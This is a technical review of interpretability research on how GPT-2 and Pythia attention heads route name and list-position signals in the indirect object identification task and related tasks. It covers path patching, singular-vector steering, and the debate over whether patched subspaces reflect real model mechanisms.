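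## The same link in another task and in other models

Wang and colleagues studied one task in GPT-2 small, so their results can't show whether other tasks and models use the same mechanism. Later studies looked for it elsewhere. Some show only that a model does the IOI task well, others show that it has the same types of heads, and a few show that one set of heads changes where another set attends.

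### The IOI task in GPT-2 medium

GPT-2 medium has 24 layers with 16 heads in each. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at it and found that only a few heads directly affect the logits, as in the smaller model. But not all of these heads attend to the two names, which suggested more complex behaviour.

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick then traced the whole chain in GPT-2 medium and found the query link there too. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they used new prompts that repeated the other name, which inverts both the token signal and the position signal. By patching into the queries of five name movers, they identified three S-inhibition heads: 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 (one appendix gives the last as 13.14).

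GPT-2 medium also lowers the repeated name's logit directly. Its negative head, 19.1, attends to S2 and has a larger direct effect on the logit difference than any other head. In GPT-2 small, the negative heads instead lower the correct name's logit, which hurts performance. GPT-2 medium's S-inhibition head 12.3 also writes against the unembedding direction of the name it attends to, so one head can both change the name movers' queries and directly lower a name's logit.

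### The Colored Objects task

The same team chose the Colored Objects task as a second task because it has little in common with IOI on the surface. The model reads a list such as "a green cup, a red ball, and a brown pen", followed by a question about the colour of one object. A solved example comes first, to show that the answer should be a colour. The 1,000 prompts use 17 kinds of object and eight colours. GPT-2 medium always predicted one of the three colours in the list, but it was right only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

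Path patching revealed a chain much like the one for IOI. Duplicate token and induction heads respond to the second "ball", in the question. Other heads carry information from the question to END, where it enters the queries of mover heads, the counterparts of the name movers. The mover heads attend to the colours in the list and copy one of them. Most of these heads, including 15.14 and 16.15, also copy names in the IOI task.

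However, different heads change the movers' queries: 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15, which the team called content gatherer heads. They attend from END mostly to the repeated object and the word "color". When the team blocked their attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to guessing. Blocking the same attention in randomly chosen heads from these layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

The content gatherers must write more than "ball" into the mover heads' queries to steer them to "red". In "a red ball", the model computes the vector at "red" without access to the later word "ball", so the key there can't encode which object is red. The query could pick out "red" by its place in the list, for example, or by the colour itself, which earlier heads could have collected at the first "ball". The team's experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

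The three S-inhibition heads were slightly harmful here, since patching them out of the mover heads' queries raised the logit difference by 1–3%. They put some attention on the colours, but spread it across right and wrong ones and the answer to the solved example. In the IOI task a repeated name determines where they attend, but no colour in the list has to be repeated. The team suggests that information about which object the question concerns may reach END too late for them to use. The content gatherers are in layers 11 and 12, and the S-inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13.

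### What the 78% overlap measures

To compare the two circuits, the team took the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching. This selected 32 heads across the two tasks, of which 25 (78%) were important in both. The other seven were the three S-inhibition heads and 19.1, which matter only for IOI, and the three content gatherers, which matter only for Colored Objects. The overlap therefore comes from the heads that detect repetition and the heads that copy the answer. It doesn't include the S-inhibition heads, so it isn't evidence that the model reuses their link to the mover heads.

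The overlap is still well above what the team found for less similar tasks. When the model completes a range of years with a plausible end date, only four of the 18 components in its circuit also matter for Colored Objects, and three matter for IOI. When it names a country's capital, a quarter of the circuit's components overlap with both tasks. These figures are fractions of one circuit, not of the two circuits combined, but that difference can't explain such a large gap.

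Counting shared heads is less informative in larger models. Of the ten heads with the strongest direct effects on each task, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet four of XL's ten IOI heads still acted as mover heads on Colored Objects. A larger model has more heads that can do the same job, so two tasks may use the same mechanism without sharing heads. The team compared only direct effects on the logits, so they did not test the query link in either model.

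### Making the S-inhibition heads attend to the wrong colours

If the S-inhibition heads fail on Colored Objects only because they attend to the wrong places, correcting their attention should make the rest of the IOI mechanism work. The team tested this by forcing heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 to split their attention from END equally between the two wrong colours on each prompt. They did the same with negative head 19.1 and left the weights of all four heads unchanged.

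| Heads made to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| none | 49.6% |
| 19.1 | 78.1% |
| 12.3, 13.4, 13.13 | 81.5% |
| all four | 93.7% |

With all four heads altered, the model corrected 441 of its 504 errors and made no new ones.

The accuracy alone doesn't show that the query link was involved. The team used the right answer to choose where the heads should attend, so any head that lowers the score of what it attends to would have helped. Head 19.1 does this, and head 12.3 does to some extent, although the team found its direct effect too small to explain the improvement.

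The change in the mover heads is better evidence. On prompts the model had already answered correctly, their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%. The team had altered the other heads' output only at END, which comes after all the colours and so can't affect the colours' keys. The mover heads' preference among the colours must therefore have changed through their queries. Head 19.1 can't be the cause, because the main mover heads are in layers 15 to 19, so none comes after it. The signal may still have passed through MLPs or other heads.

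The intervention is stronger evidence for a reusable link than the overlap. Two tasks can share a head for unrelated reasons, and the overlap doesn't show whether the shared heads affect one another in the same way. The intervention tested a prediction from the IOI task that the mover heads should attend less to a token when the S-inhibition heads attend to it. The prediction held for colours in a list, as it had for names in a sentence. It could have failed if the S-inhibition heads' outputs affected the mover heads' queries only when the S-inhibition heads attended to names.

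The experiment shows that the link still works on Colored Objects when the S-inhibition heads receive the right input, but not that GPT-2 medium uses it there without intervention. It also doesn't show whether the reused signal identifies a token or a position. In the IOI task, the S-inhibition heads read the position signal at S2, where earlier heads have written it. In this experiment they read directly from the wrong colours, so they may have passed on the colours' identities, their places in the list or both.

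### The query link in Pythia

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied the IOI task outside the GPT-2 family, in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training. They used path patching to find the heads that affect the name movers, then removed each head's position signal but kept its token signal. They counted a head as an S-inhibition head only if this lowered the logit difference and made the name movers attend less to the IO and more to the subject.

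A head that changed only the name movers' values would not meet the requirement about attention, and a head writing at END could not change their keys at the IO or S1. The test is therefore good evidence of query composition, even though the paper describes the receivers as the name movers in general rather than their queries specifically.

Tigges and colleagues then measured the S-inhibition heads' share of the total effect on the name movers. They divided the sum of these heads' absolute effects by the sum for all earlier heads. The scores for this and the other links in the circuit were generally above 50%. So the S-inhibition heads are a major influence on the name movers, but heads that the team didn't classify may account for much of the rest of the effect.

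Once the circuit had formed, these scores stayed fairly steady during training, even though individual heads changed roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, while other heads took over. The link between the two types of head can therefore outlast the heads that implement it. But the models share an architecture and training data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models.

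Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick's *Talking Heads* (2024) also found the link in the 160-million-parameter model, where path patching showed S-inhibition head 6.6 acting on mover head 9.5. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues' *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists Tigges and colleagues' circuit, which also has 6.6 as an S-inhibition head, along with 7.2 and 7.9. That circuit's name movers are 8.2, 8.10, 9.4 and 10.7, which do not include 9.5.

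Such labels describe what a head does on the prompts used to test it. Haklay and colleagues checked head 2.6, which is labeled a previous-token head in the same circuit, on 150 samples of ordinary text. It attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. The S-inhibition labels also come from IOI prompts, so we can't tell from them what those heads do in other text.

### Heads that lower the repeated name directly

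Dahiya and Blondin, who followed Pythia's head 8.9 through training, had chosen it by a different test. In each of three fully trained models, they replaced each head's output with its average, one head at a time, and selected the head whose replacement lowered the logit difference most. The table gives the selected head's attention from END to S2, how far its output points along the repeated name's unembedding direction, and the logit difference before and after replacement.

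| Model | Head | Attention to S2 | Output along the name's direction | Logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 160M | 8.9 | 0.934 | −6.22 | 3.79 → 1.13 |
| 410M | 12.12 | 0.336 | −2.10 | 3.09 → 1.34 |
| 1B | 11.0 | 0.527 | −7.27 | 3.23 → 1.63 |

The heads make a large contribution, but the models still chose the right name on 78%, 90% and 99% of prompts without them.

Dahiya and Blondin did not test whether these heads also act through later heads' queries. The fall in logit difference is a total effect, and the projections can't show how much of it is direct, because they are not on the same scale.

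Their only experiment on routes was on the inputs to these heads. When they replaced the first MLP's output with its output from a prompt without a repeated name, 8.9's attention to S2 fell from 0.93 to 0.68. Almost none of this effect travelled directly from the MLP to the head, so other components must carry the information between them. Testing whether 8.9 steers name movers would require patching its output into the queries of later name movers such as 9.4 and 10.7. Head 8.9 is not among the three S-inhibition heads in Tigges and colleagues' circuit, which makes a large effect less likely but doesn't exclude it.

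Direct suppression helps with the IOI task in both GPT-2 medium and Pythia. Tigges and colleagues found that copy suppression heads in Pythia lower the wrong name's logit. They also found that these heads, unlike the name movers, don't rely on the S-inhibition heads' output. A model can therefore do well on the task partly by lowering John's logit and partly by turning its name movers away from John, and we can't tell from its performance alone how much each contributes.

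### Which part recurs

The behaviour itself recurs most widely. Dahiya and Blondin found that the fully trained OLMo-1B, a model from a third family, chose the right name on every prompt. Replacing its vectors at S2 with those from a prompt without a repeated name lowered the logit difference by 5.1, enough to give the wrong name the higher logit. The same replacement lowered the difference by about 4 in Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. All three models therefore depend on information at S2, but these results don't show which heads use it or whether it enters any head's query.

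The same types of head appear in GPT-2 medium and Pythia, but their locations vary even between models with the same architecture. Dahiya and Blondin examined two GPT-2 small models that Stanford researchers had trained independently. The head that contributed most to suppressing the repeated name was 10.10 in one model and 10.7 in the other. In OpenAI's GPT-2 small, 10.7 is one of the negative heads.

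There is evidence for the query link in GPT-2 medium and in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The link is more general than S-inhibition, because on Colored Objects, content gatherers steer many of the same mover heads in GPT-2 medium instead. In both tasks, a copying head's query depends on earlier heads, but different earlier heads supply the signal.

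## Directions in the weights that carry the signal

If the S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries, the connection should be visible in the weights as well as in path patching. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo and colleagues found that each S-inhibition head in GPT-2 small has one direction that matches name mover 9.9 much better than its other directions do. They also found that a vector along such a direction can determine which of two names 9.9 avoids.

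### The composition score

They started with the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues had introduced to measure how much one head reads from another. For query composition it is

$$C = \frac{\lVert W_{OV}^\top W_{QK} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{OV} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{QK} \rVert_F}$$

where $W_{OV}$ belongs to the earlier head and $W_{QK}$ to the later one. The Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 if the later head's query reads none of the directions in which the earlier head writes, and it is high if the directions that the earlier head writes most strongly are also those that the later head reads most strongly.

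Two unrelated heads overlap a little by chance, so Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shape. Richard Wang calculates the chance level exactly in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026). If the two heads' directions are randomly oriented relative to each other, the squared score averages $1/d$, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. GPT-2 small has a width of 768, so the chance level is $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 0.036.

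The score had worked on small attention-only models, but Merullo and colleagues found it too noisy in GPT-2 small, where pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. One reason is that above-chance scores are common, so they do little to identify particular pairs. In Richard Wang's survey of the same model, 61% of head pairs scored significantly above chance for query composition and another 27% significantly below it.

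The composition score also gives most weight to the directions along which a head's matrices stretch vectors most, whether or not these carry the signal of interest. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* proposes a measure that ignores the stretching and compares only the subspace the earlier head writes to with the subspace the later head's query weights read from. The paper ranked pairs of GPT-2 small heads by each measure and checked how well the rankings picked out 36 heads with known roles. A perfect ranking would get 1 and a random one about 0.25, since a quarter of the heads count as correct. For connections through the query, the new measure got 0.446 and the composition score 0.227. One of the strongest connections under the new measure runs from S-inhibition head 8.10 to name mover 9.6.

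### Splitting a head into 64 parts

Merullo and colleagues kept the composition score but applied it to parts of a head. They obtained the parts by singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simpler ones:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{k=0}^{63} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

The vectors $v_k$ are the directions the head reads, and the vectors $u_k$ are the directions it writes. The vectors in each set have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Each singular value $\sigma_k$ gives the strength of one part, and the parts are ordered from strongest to weakest. GPT-2 small's OV matrices are 768 by 768, but each head passes everything through 64 dimensions, so at most 64 singular values are nonzero.

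Each term in the sum is a rank-one matrix. It takes the dot product of the incoming vector with $v_k$, multiplies the result by $\sigma_k$ and writes that amount of $u_k$, so its output is always a positive or negative multiple of the same vector. Merullo and colleagues identify each term by adding a third number, also counted from zero, to the head's label, so 8.6.2 is the term of head 8.6 with the third-largest singular value.

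Each part has its own composition score with a later head. The singular value cancels out, which leaves

$$C_k = \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^\top u_k \rVert}{\lVert W_{QK} \rVert_F}$$

This measures how well the part's direction matches what the later head reads, regardless of how strongly the part writes. Because the vectors $v_k$ are at right angles, the squared score of the whole head is a weighted average of its parts' squared scores:

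$$C^2 = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2\, C_k^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

The average can hide a strong connection. Suppose that all 64 parts have the same singular value and that the later head reads 64 directions equally strongly. One part writes exactly along one of those directions, and the rest match no better than chance. That part scores 0.125 and the others score about 0.036. The whole head scores 0.039, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

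The S-inhibition heads resemble this example. Part 8.6.2 matches name mover 9.9 better than any of the other 63 parts of head 8.6, scoring five standard deviations above their average. One part also stands out in each of the other three S-inhibition heads: 7.3.1, 7.9.6 and 8.10.1.

Value composition gave a similar result. Two parts of duplicate token head 3.0 match the S-inhibition heads much better than its other parts do. On long sequences of random tokens, these two directions separate tokens that have occurred before from tokens that have not. But Merullo and colleagues found no part that stood out in the key composition between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5. This connection uses either many directions or a few that don't coincide with the head's singular vectors.

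The second possibility matters because singular vectors need not correspond to anything the model represents. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, give a partial reason to expect this correspondence. They trained a toy model in which a head had to attend to a token when one feature was present at the query position and another at the key position. After training, a pair of singular vectors in the head's QK matrix lined up with the two features. They also proved that the match is exact if the model's features are spread evenly in all directions, and approximate if the features overlap only a little.

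Their argument is about QK matrices, but Merullo and colleagues split OV matrices, so it supports the method only by analogy. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) uses both matrices and treats a head as a channel that carries information when two tokens match its singular vectors. For the S-inhibition heads, changing individual parts and observing where head 9.9 attends gives more direct evidence.

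### Removing parts of a head

To delete a part, Merullo and colleagues set its singular value to zero and rebuilt the head's value and output matrices. They ran the edited model on IOI prompts and measured 9.9's preference for the IO, which is its attention to the IO minus its attention to S1. This preference ranges from −1 (all attention on S1) to 1 (all attention on the IO), and averages about 0.7 in the unmodified model.

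Deleting the best-matching part of a single head generally lowered this preference by 7–14%, to between 0.60 and 0.65. Deleting it from head 7.3 had little effect, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that 7.3 contributes least of the four. These percentages describe changes in where 9.9 attends, and the model's logit difference may change by a different amount.

Deleting a head's main channel to 9.9 caused a drop of only 7–14%, perhaps because each deletion left the other three S-inhibition heads intact. Merullo and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping only one part of each S-inhibition head.

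| Parts kept in each S-inhibition head | 9.9's preference for the IO |
| --- | --- |
| all 64 | about 0.7 |
| the part that best matches 9.9 | about 0.3 |
| the part with the largest singular value | 0.04 |

The best-matching parts have a much larger effect than the parts that write most strongly. But more than half of the preference disappears without the remaining parts, so one direction per head does not carry the whole signal. The missing portion may include the token signal, because a single direction can distinguish two positions by its sign but could hardly identify each of the many names in IOI prompts.

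Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, also found that the S-inhibition heads and name movers each use several directions. They gave every singular direction in GPT-2 small's attention heads and MLPs a weight between 0 and 1, then trained the weights to reproduce the model's predictions with as few directions as possible. On the IOI task, about 9% of the directions were enough for an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the full model. Some of the directions kept in these heads may do something other than link the two groups, since the training rewarded any direction that helped reproduce the output. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not establish what each direction causes.

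### Steering a name mover with a vector from the weights

Since each part writes along a single line, an experimenter can replace the head's output with any point on that line. Merullo and colleagues did this with 8.10.1, replacing the entire output of head 8.10 with $\alpha u$, where $u$ is the part's writing direction and $\alpha$ is a number between −200 and 200. Head 8.10's attention and the values it would have carried from S2 then have no effect on the result. The experiment used 200 prompts, half with the IO first and half with S1 first.

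| Prompt | Negative $\alpha$: 9.9 shifts towards | Positive $\alpha$: 9.9 shifts towards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mary and John … John | John | Mary |
| John and Mary … John | Mary | John |

In both kinds of prompt, a negative value makes 9.9 avoid the first name, and a positive value makes it avoid the second.

This pattern shows that the direction carries a position signal. It can't carry a token signal, because the experimenters add the same vector whatever the names are, and a vector that identified John would have no such effect on a prompt about Anna and Tom. The direction also doesn't mean "avoid the repeated name", because then a given value of $\alpha$ would change 9.9's preference for the IO in the same way on both kinds of prompt. Instead, the change reverses when the names swap places.

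The vector therefore works as a pointer, giving an item's place in the context and not its identity. This works only because the keys at the two names already differ by position. The prompt still supplies those keys, and the other three S-inhibition heads still process the prompt as usual. The experiment removes only the prompt's influence on head 8.10's output, and a large enough vector from that head can outweigh the other three.

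Merullo and colleagues repeated the test with directions that should not matter, including another part of head 8.6 (8.6.10) and a part of a different head in the same layer (8.0.0). These did not give the same control over position. Along the inhibition directions, the heads' unedited outputs fall on one side of zero when the model should avoid the first name and on the other side when it should avoid the second, so the two signs are not just a product of the intervention. Still, researchers disagree about how far such interventions can show that a model itself uses a direction.

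Merullo and colleagues also changed the signal one step earlier. They took the two directions from duplicate token head 3.0 and added a vector in that plane at the IO or S1, just before the S-inhibition heads. This also shifted head 9.9's attention between the names, but less than the vectors from the S-inhibition heads did. Two other directions from head 3.0, used as a control, did not have this effect.

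Like the earlier experiments, the steering test can't distinguish "first name" from "name before 'and'". A task with more than two items gives some evidence on this.

### Recalling an item from a list

Merullo and colleagues found that, on ordinary web text, the S-inhibition heads are most active in lists and other places where a repetition would be wrong. After "serotonin, dopamine, and", for example, the heads attend to the items already named. This suggested that they might help the model keep track of its place in longer lists.

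To test this, the team built a task called Laundry List. The first sentence lists some objects to buy, such as "a plate, a pear, a pen, and a textbook". The second sentence mentions all but one of them in a shuffled order, as in "First, I will get the plate, the pen, the pear, and then the", and the model has to supply the missing object. Because the order and wording change, the model can't solve the task by using its induction heads to continue a repeated sequence. The lists contain 3 to 20 objects, drawn from a set of 22, with 250 prompts for each length.

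GPT-2 small chose the right object on 64% of prompts with three objects, and its accuracy fell as the lists grew. It was strongly biased towards the last object in the first sentence, whether or not that object was correct. The S-inhibition heads were very active and attended to the objects the second sentence had already repeated, as expected from the IOI results.

The team then repeated the steering test. Scaling one direction made 9.9 attend mostly to the first or last object, and no value of $\alpha$ reliably selected one from the middle. The formula for the attention score suggests why. Adding $\alpha u$ at the query position changes the score of object $j$ by $\alpha$ times a fixed number, which depends on how well $u$ matches that object's key. Suppose that the numbers for three objects are −1, 0 and 1. A large positive $\alpha$ favours the third object and a large negative one favours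 the first, but no value favours the second over both of its neighbours. (This leaves out the normalisation and the other terms in the score.)

A second direction can solve the problem. If the three objects have the coordinates (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), a push along the second axis raises the middle object's score the most. Each object has a wedge of the plane, starting at the origin, in which a push raises its score more than the others'. Adding objects makes the wedges narrower, and an object whose coordinates lie inside the shape formed by the others has no wedge.

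Merullo and colleagues found regions of this kind when they used three directions, one from each S-inhibition head except 7.3. They list the directions as 7.9.6, 8.6.2 and 8.6.10, but the last is probably a misprint for 8.10.1, since 8.6.10 was one of their controls in the steering test. They varied each component from −100 to 100 in steps of 10, which gives 9,261 combinations. For each combination, they ran all the prompts of a given list length and recorded which place in the list received most of 9.9's attention on average.

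With short lists, the space divided cleanly into regions by object position. The first and last objects had large regions, and each additional object took up a wedge between them. At about 9 or 10 objects, the wedges became small and began to break up. Merullo and colleagues see this as a limit on how many items the inhibition channel can distinguish.

The neat regions also show that the keys contain more information about order than which side of "and" an object is on. In the first sentence, every object except the last comes before "and", so the side alone could not let 9.9 single out the second object of five. 9.9's query can use this finer information. On a standard IOI prompt, though, the S-inhibition heads might still write a signal that depends only on the side of "and", since two values are enough there.

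### Giving the model the answer's place

The team next tested whether they could use the three directions to improve the model's answers. For each prompt, they looked up the correct object's place in the first sentence and set the three components to a point in that place's region. With three objects, accuracy rose from 64% to 86%. With eight, it reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four.

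The intervention gives the model a pointer to the answer's position in the list, which the model would normally have to work out. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't mean that GPT-2 small became better at finding the missing object. The experiment does show that the pointer affects the model's final prediction as well as 9.9's attention, and that later components can often turn a position in the list into the right word.

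The results also suggest that the model fails for more than one reason. With three objects, the regions are large and distinct, yet the unmodified model is wrong 36% of the time. Supplying the right pointer removes about three fifths of those errors, so the model could often have retrieved the object but did not select the right place. With eight objects, the model is wrong on about half the prompts even with the right pointer. Crowding in the three-dimensional space may account for some of these errors. Others may come from heads that the three directions don't control, or from the range of values, which Merullo and colleagues note may not be the best.

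Accuracy also falls with list length in larger models from the Pythia and OPT families, but more slowly. The Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters still did well with up to about 10 objects. The team did not look for the inhibition channel in these models, so the limit at 9 or 10 items applies only to the three directions in GPT-2 small. A larger model might have a similar channel that handles more items, or it might use another mechanism.

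### Rotary models and unknown heads

The composition score for queries assumes that a head has one fixed QK matrix. GPT-2 does, because it adds position information to the residual stream at the start. In a model with rotary position embeddings, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is instead

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{i-j} W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is again the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the rotation $R_{i-j}$ depends on the distance between the positions. The query and key matrices no longer combine into a single product, so Merullo and colleagues could not calculate query or key composition scores for such models.

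They could still study a rotary model, Pythia with 160 million parameters, by other means. Path patching had identified head 6.6 as an S-inhibition head in this model, and they found that one part of the head, 6.6.2, carries most of its inhibition signal. This part separates the two name positions as the directions in GPT-2 small do. Adding it to the head's weights at earlier points in training strengthened the inhibition, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

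They also suggested comparing the earlier head with the query weights alone, which avoids the rotation, and the projection kernel does this. In Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, a rotary model, it again picked out heads with known IOI roles better than the composition score did, scoring 0.247 against 0.140 for connections through the query. But it compares whole subspaces, so it can't identify which direction within a head carries a signal.

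A more basic limitation is that Merullo and colleagues already knew from Wang and colleagues' work which heads to examine. They could find many other heads of the IOI circuit from composition scores alone by starting from part 7.9.6, but that starting point also came from the earlier work.

Among the components of all earlier heads, the best match for 9.9 was 8.3.0, which is not in an S-inhibition head. Deleting it changed 9.9's preference for the IO by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 seems to attend to words that would fit the current context. After "I am reading the", it gave about 35% of its attention to an earlier "book", but only about 5% to an earlier noun that did not suit the verb. Adding a large multiple of 8.3.0's direction to the residual stream raised 9.9's average attention to the word that 8.3 attended to from 9% to 12%, though not consistently across examples. A search that used only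 the weights would therefore have ranked 8.3 above every S-inhibition head, even though it contributes almost nothing to the name mover's choice on IOI prompts.

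## Whether a direction that changes the output is one the model uses

When Merullo and colleagues added a vector along one direction, name mover 9.9 attended to a different name. This shows that the direction can affect the model's attention, but not that the model uses it on ordinary prompts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that researchers easily confuse the two. Their test case was the position signal that runs from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers. (The paper predates the same team's work on sparse autoencoders.)

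### Patching a single direction

Subspace patching is activation patching that replaces only the part of an activation lying along chosen directions. For one direction, given by a vector $v$ of length 1, the patched activation is

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_{\text{base}} + (v^\top a_{\text{source}} - v^\top a_{\text{base}})\,v$$

where the base prompt is the one the model is processing and the source prompt supplies the new value.

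Makelov and colleagues paired prompts that differ only in the order of the names, such as "Mary and John … John" and "John and Mary … John". The right answer is Mary in both, but the model should avoid the second name in the first prompt and the first name in the other. Patching only the position signal from one prompt into the other therefore makes the name movers avoid Mary's position, and the model should answer John.

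They measured success in two ways. The fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD) is

$$\text{FLDD} = 1 - \frac{\text{logit difference after the patch}}{\text{logit difference before the patch}}$$

averaged over prompts. At 0% the patch has changed nothing, at 100% it has removed the preference for Mary, and at 200% it has fully reversed it. A negative score means that the model has become surer of Mary. Interchange accuracy is the share of patched runs in which the model predicts John. It can stay low even when John outscores Mary, because a third word may outscore both.

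Changing the position signal alone should not produce a score of 200%, because the token signal still counts against John. Wang and colleagues inverted the position and left the name unchanged, and their result corresponds to an FLDD of about 128%.

### A direction built from two unrelated parts

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first coordinate is 1 when the model should avoid the second name and −1 when it should avoid the first name, but no later component reads it. The second coordinate is 0 on every real prompt, but later components do read it, and a negative value would make the name movers avoid the first name. Let the base activation be (1, 0) and the source activation be (−1, 0).

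| What the experimenter patches | Patched activation | Value that later components read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the whole activation | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| the direction (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| the direction (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |
| the diagonal (1, −1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate causally disconnected and the second dormant. Patching either one alone has no effect. The first diagonal combines the disconnected coordinate's variation with the dormant coordinate's influence, so patching it changes the answer as if it carried a position signal. Without the patch, this activation gives later components no information about position. Patching the other diagonal has the opposite effect, and the two effects cancel when the experimenter patches the whole activation.

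If $\alpha$ is the angle between the patched direction and the disconnected coordinate, the effect is proportional to $\sin\alpha\cos\alpha$. This is largest at $\alpha = 45^\circ$, where the direction mixes the two coordinates equally, so a search for the direction with the largest effect will tend to find this diagonal.

MLPs allow many such combinations. In GPT-2 small, an MLP's hidden layer has 3,072 dimensions and its output matrix maps them to the residual stream's 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no downstream effect. Many of these can still vary with the order of the names, because the MLP computes them from a residual stream that contains the position signal.

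### The search in layer 8

Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction at END in the hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP and in the residual stream after layer 8, both of which lie between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from the layer-8 MLP, so it was a likely place for a misleading result.

In each place, the team used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching it changes the output as intended. For the stream, they also calculated a direction without training on the output. They took the difference between the name movers' attention scores for the two names and averaged its gradient over many prompts, which gives the direction in which a small change shifts that attention most. The test prompts used names, objects, places and a template that did not occur in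 training.

They then split each direction into a part that later components read and a part that those components ignore. For the MLP, the output matrix determines the split exactly. Every part of the stream is visible to at least one later head, so they based the split for the stream on the 192 dimensions that the three name movers' queries read.

| What the team patched | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
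| --- | --- | --- |
| whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| its readable part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| its ignored part | 0% | 0.0% |
| whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| trained stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| its readable part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| its ignored part | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| gradient direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| its readable part | 106.5% | 40.6% |
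| its ignored part | 2.2% | 0.0% |

The MLP direction behaves much like the diagonal in the example. It has a sizeable effect, but most of that effect disappears without the part of the direction that nothing reads. Patching the whole MLP slightly helps the model. The direction's two parts have lengths of about 0.75 and 0.65, close to an equal mix.

The two stream directions keep most of their effect when the ignored part is removed. Their cosine similarity is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. This similarity is good evidence that the model uses them, because one direction came from the model's answers and the other from the name movers' attention. Activations along both directions also clearly separate the two name orders on unpatched prompts.

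Two further experiments count against the MLP direction. In the first, the team computed the effect of a patch in an MLP with random weights and added it to the real MLP's output. DAS found a direction in the random MLP that lowered the logit difference more than the original direction did. DAS's success therefore depends on where the MLP is, not on what it has learned. In the second, the team trained a 100-dimensional subspace, because a single direction might have been too small to capture the MLP's role. The subspace reached an FLDD of 62%, but this fell to 17% when they split its directions into readable and ignored parts and patched all of these as separate directions. The same procedure barely changed the result for the residual stream.

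### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Inputs make a network's activations vary in certain directions, and nothing prevents these from overlapping with directions that the next matrix maps to zero. A faithful direction will therefore often have a component that the matrix removes, and a test that penalises such a component can reject good explanations.

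Their example is a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper. The network turns an input $x$ into the hidden vector $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, which equals $x$. Makelov and colleagues treat the third coordinate as the one that carries the signal and the diagonal between the first two as illusory. Wu and colleagues patched from input 5 into input 1. Patching the third coordinate gave an output of 5, but patching only its readable part gave 1.8, so the intended direction would fail this test.

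That result depends on the length of the vector. Wu and colleagues left the readable part at its reduced length of about 0.45, but the patching formula requires a length of 1. At that length, the output is 5 and the intended direction passes. The illusory diagonal also passes, because this network's output reads only one direction and both vectors have the same readable part, so the test can't distinguish them in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels there are artificial, since rotating the coordinates can put the illusory direction in the faithful one's role.

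The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the output of the MLP's output matrix depends on 768 input directions. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the parts to length 1, so a shorter vector does not explain the fall from 46.7% to 13.5%.

They also object that the FLDD can be large when the model's behaviour has hardly changed. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the FLDD is about 50%. They prefer interchange accuracy, and they interpret the 4.2% result as a failure to find any relevant structure, since DAS had reached about 85% on another task in their earlier work. But GPT-2 small starts with a much stronger preference for the right name than the model in their example, so an FLDD of 46.7% lowers the odds in favour of that name from roughly 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is substantial for a single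 component, because four heads write the position signal and three others are its main readers.

The two groups therefore agree that the MLP direction does not explain how the model does the task, but disagree about whether it is a misleading success or a plain failure. Wu and colleagues apply a similar criticism to experiments on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, where Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction trained this way may only make the model return the source prompt's answer.

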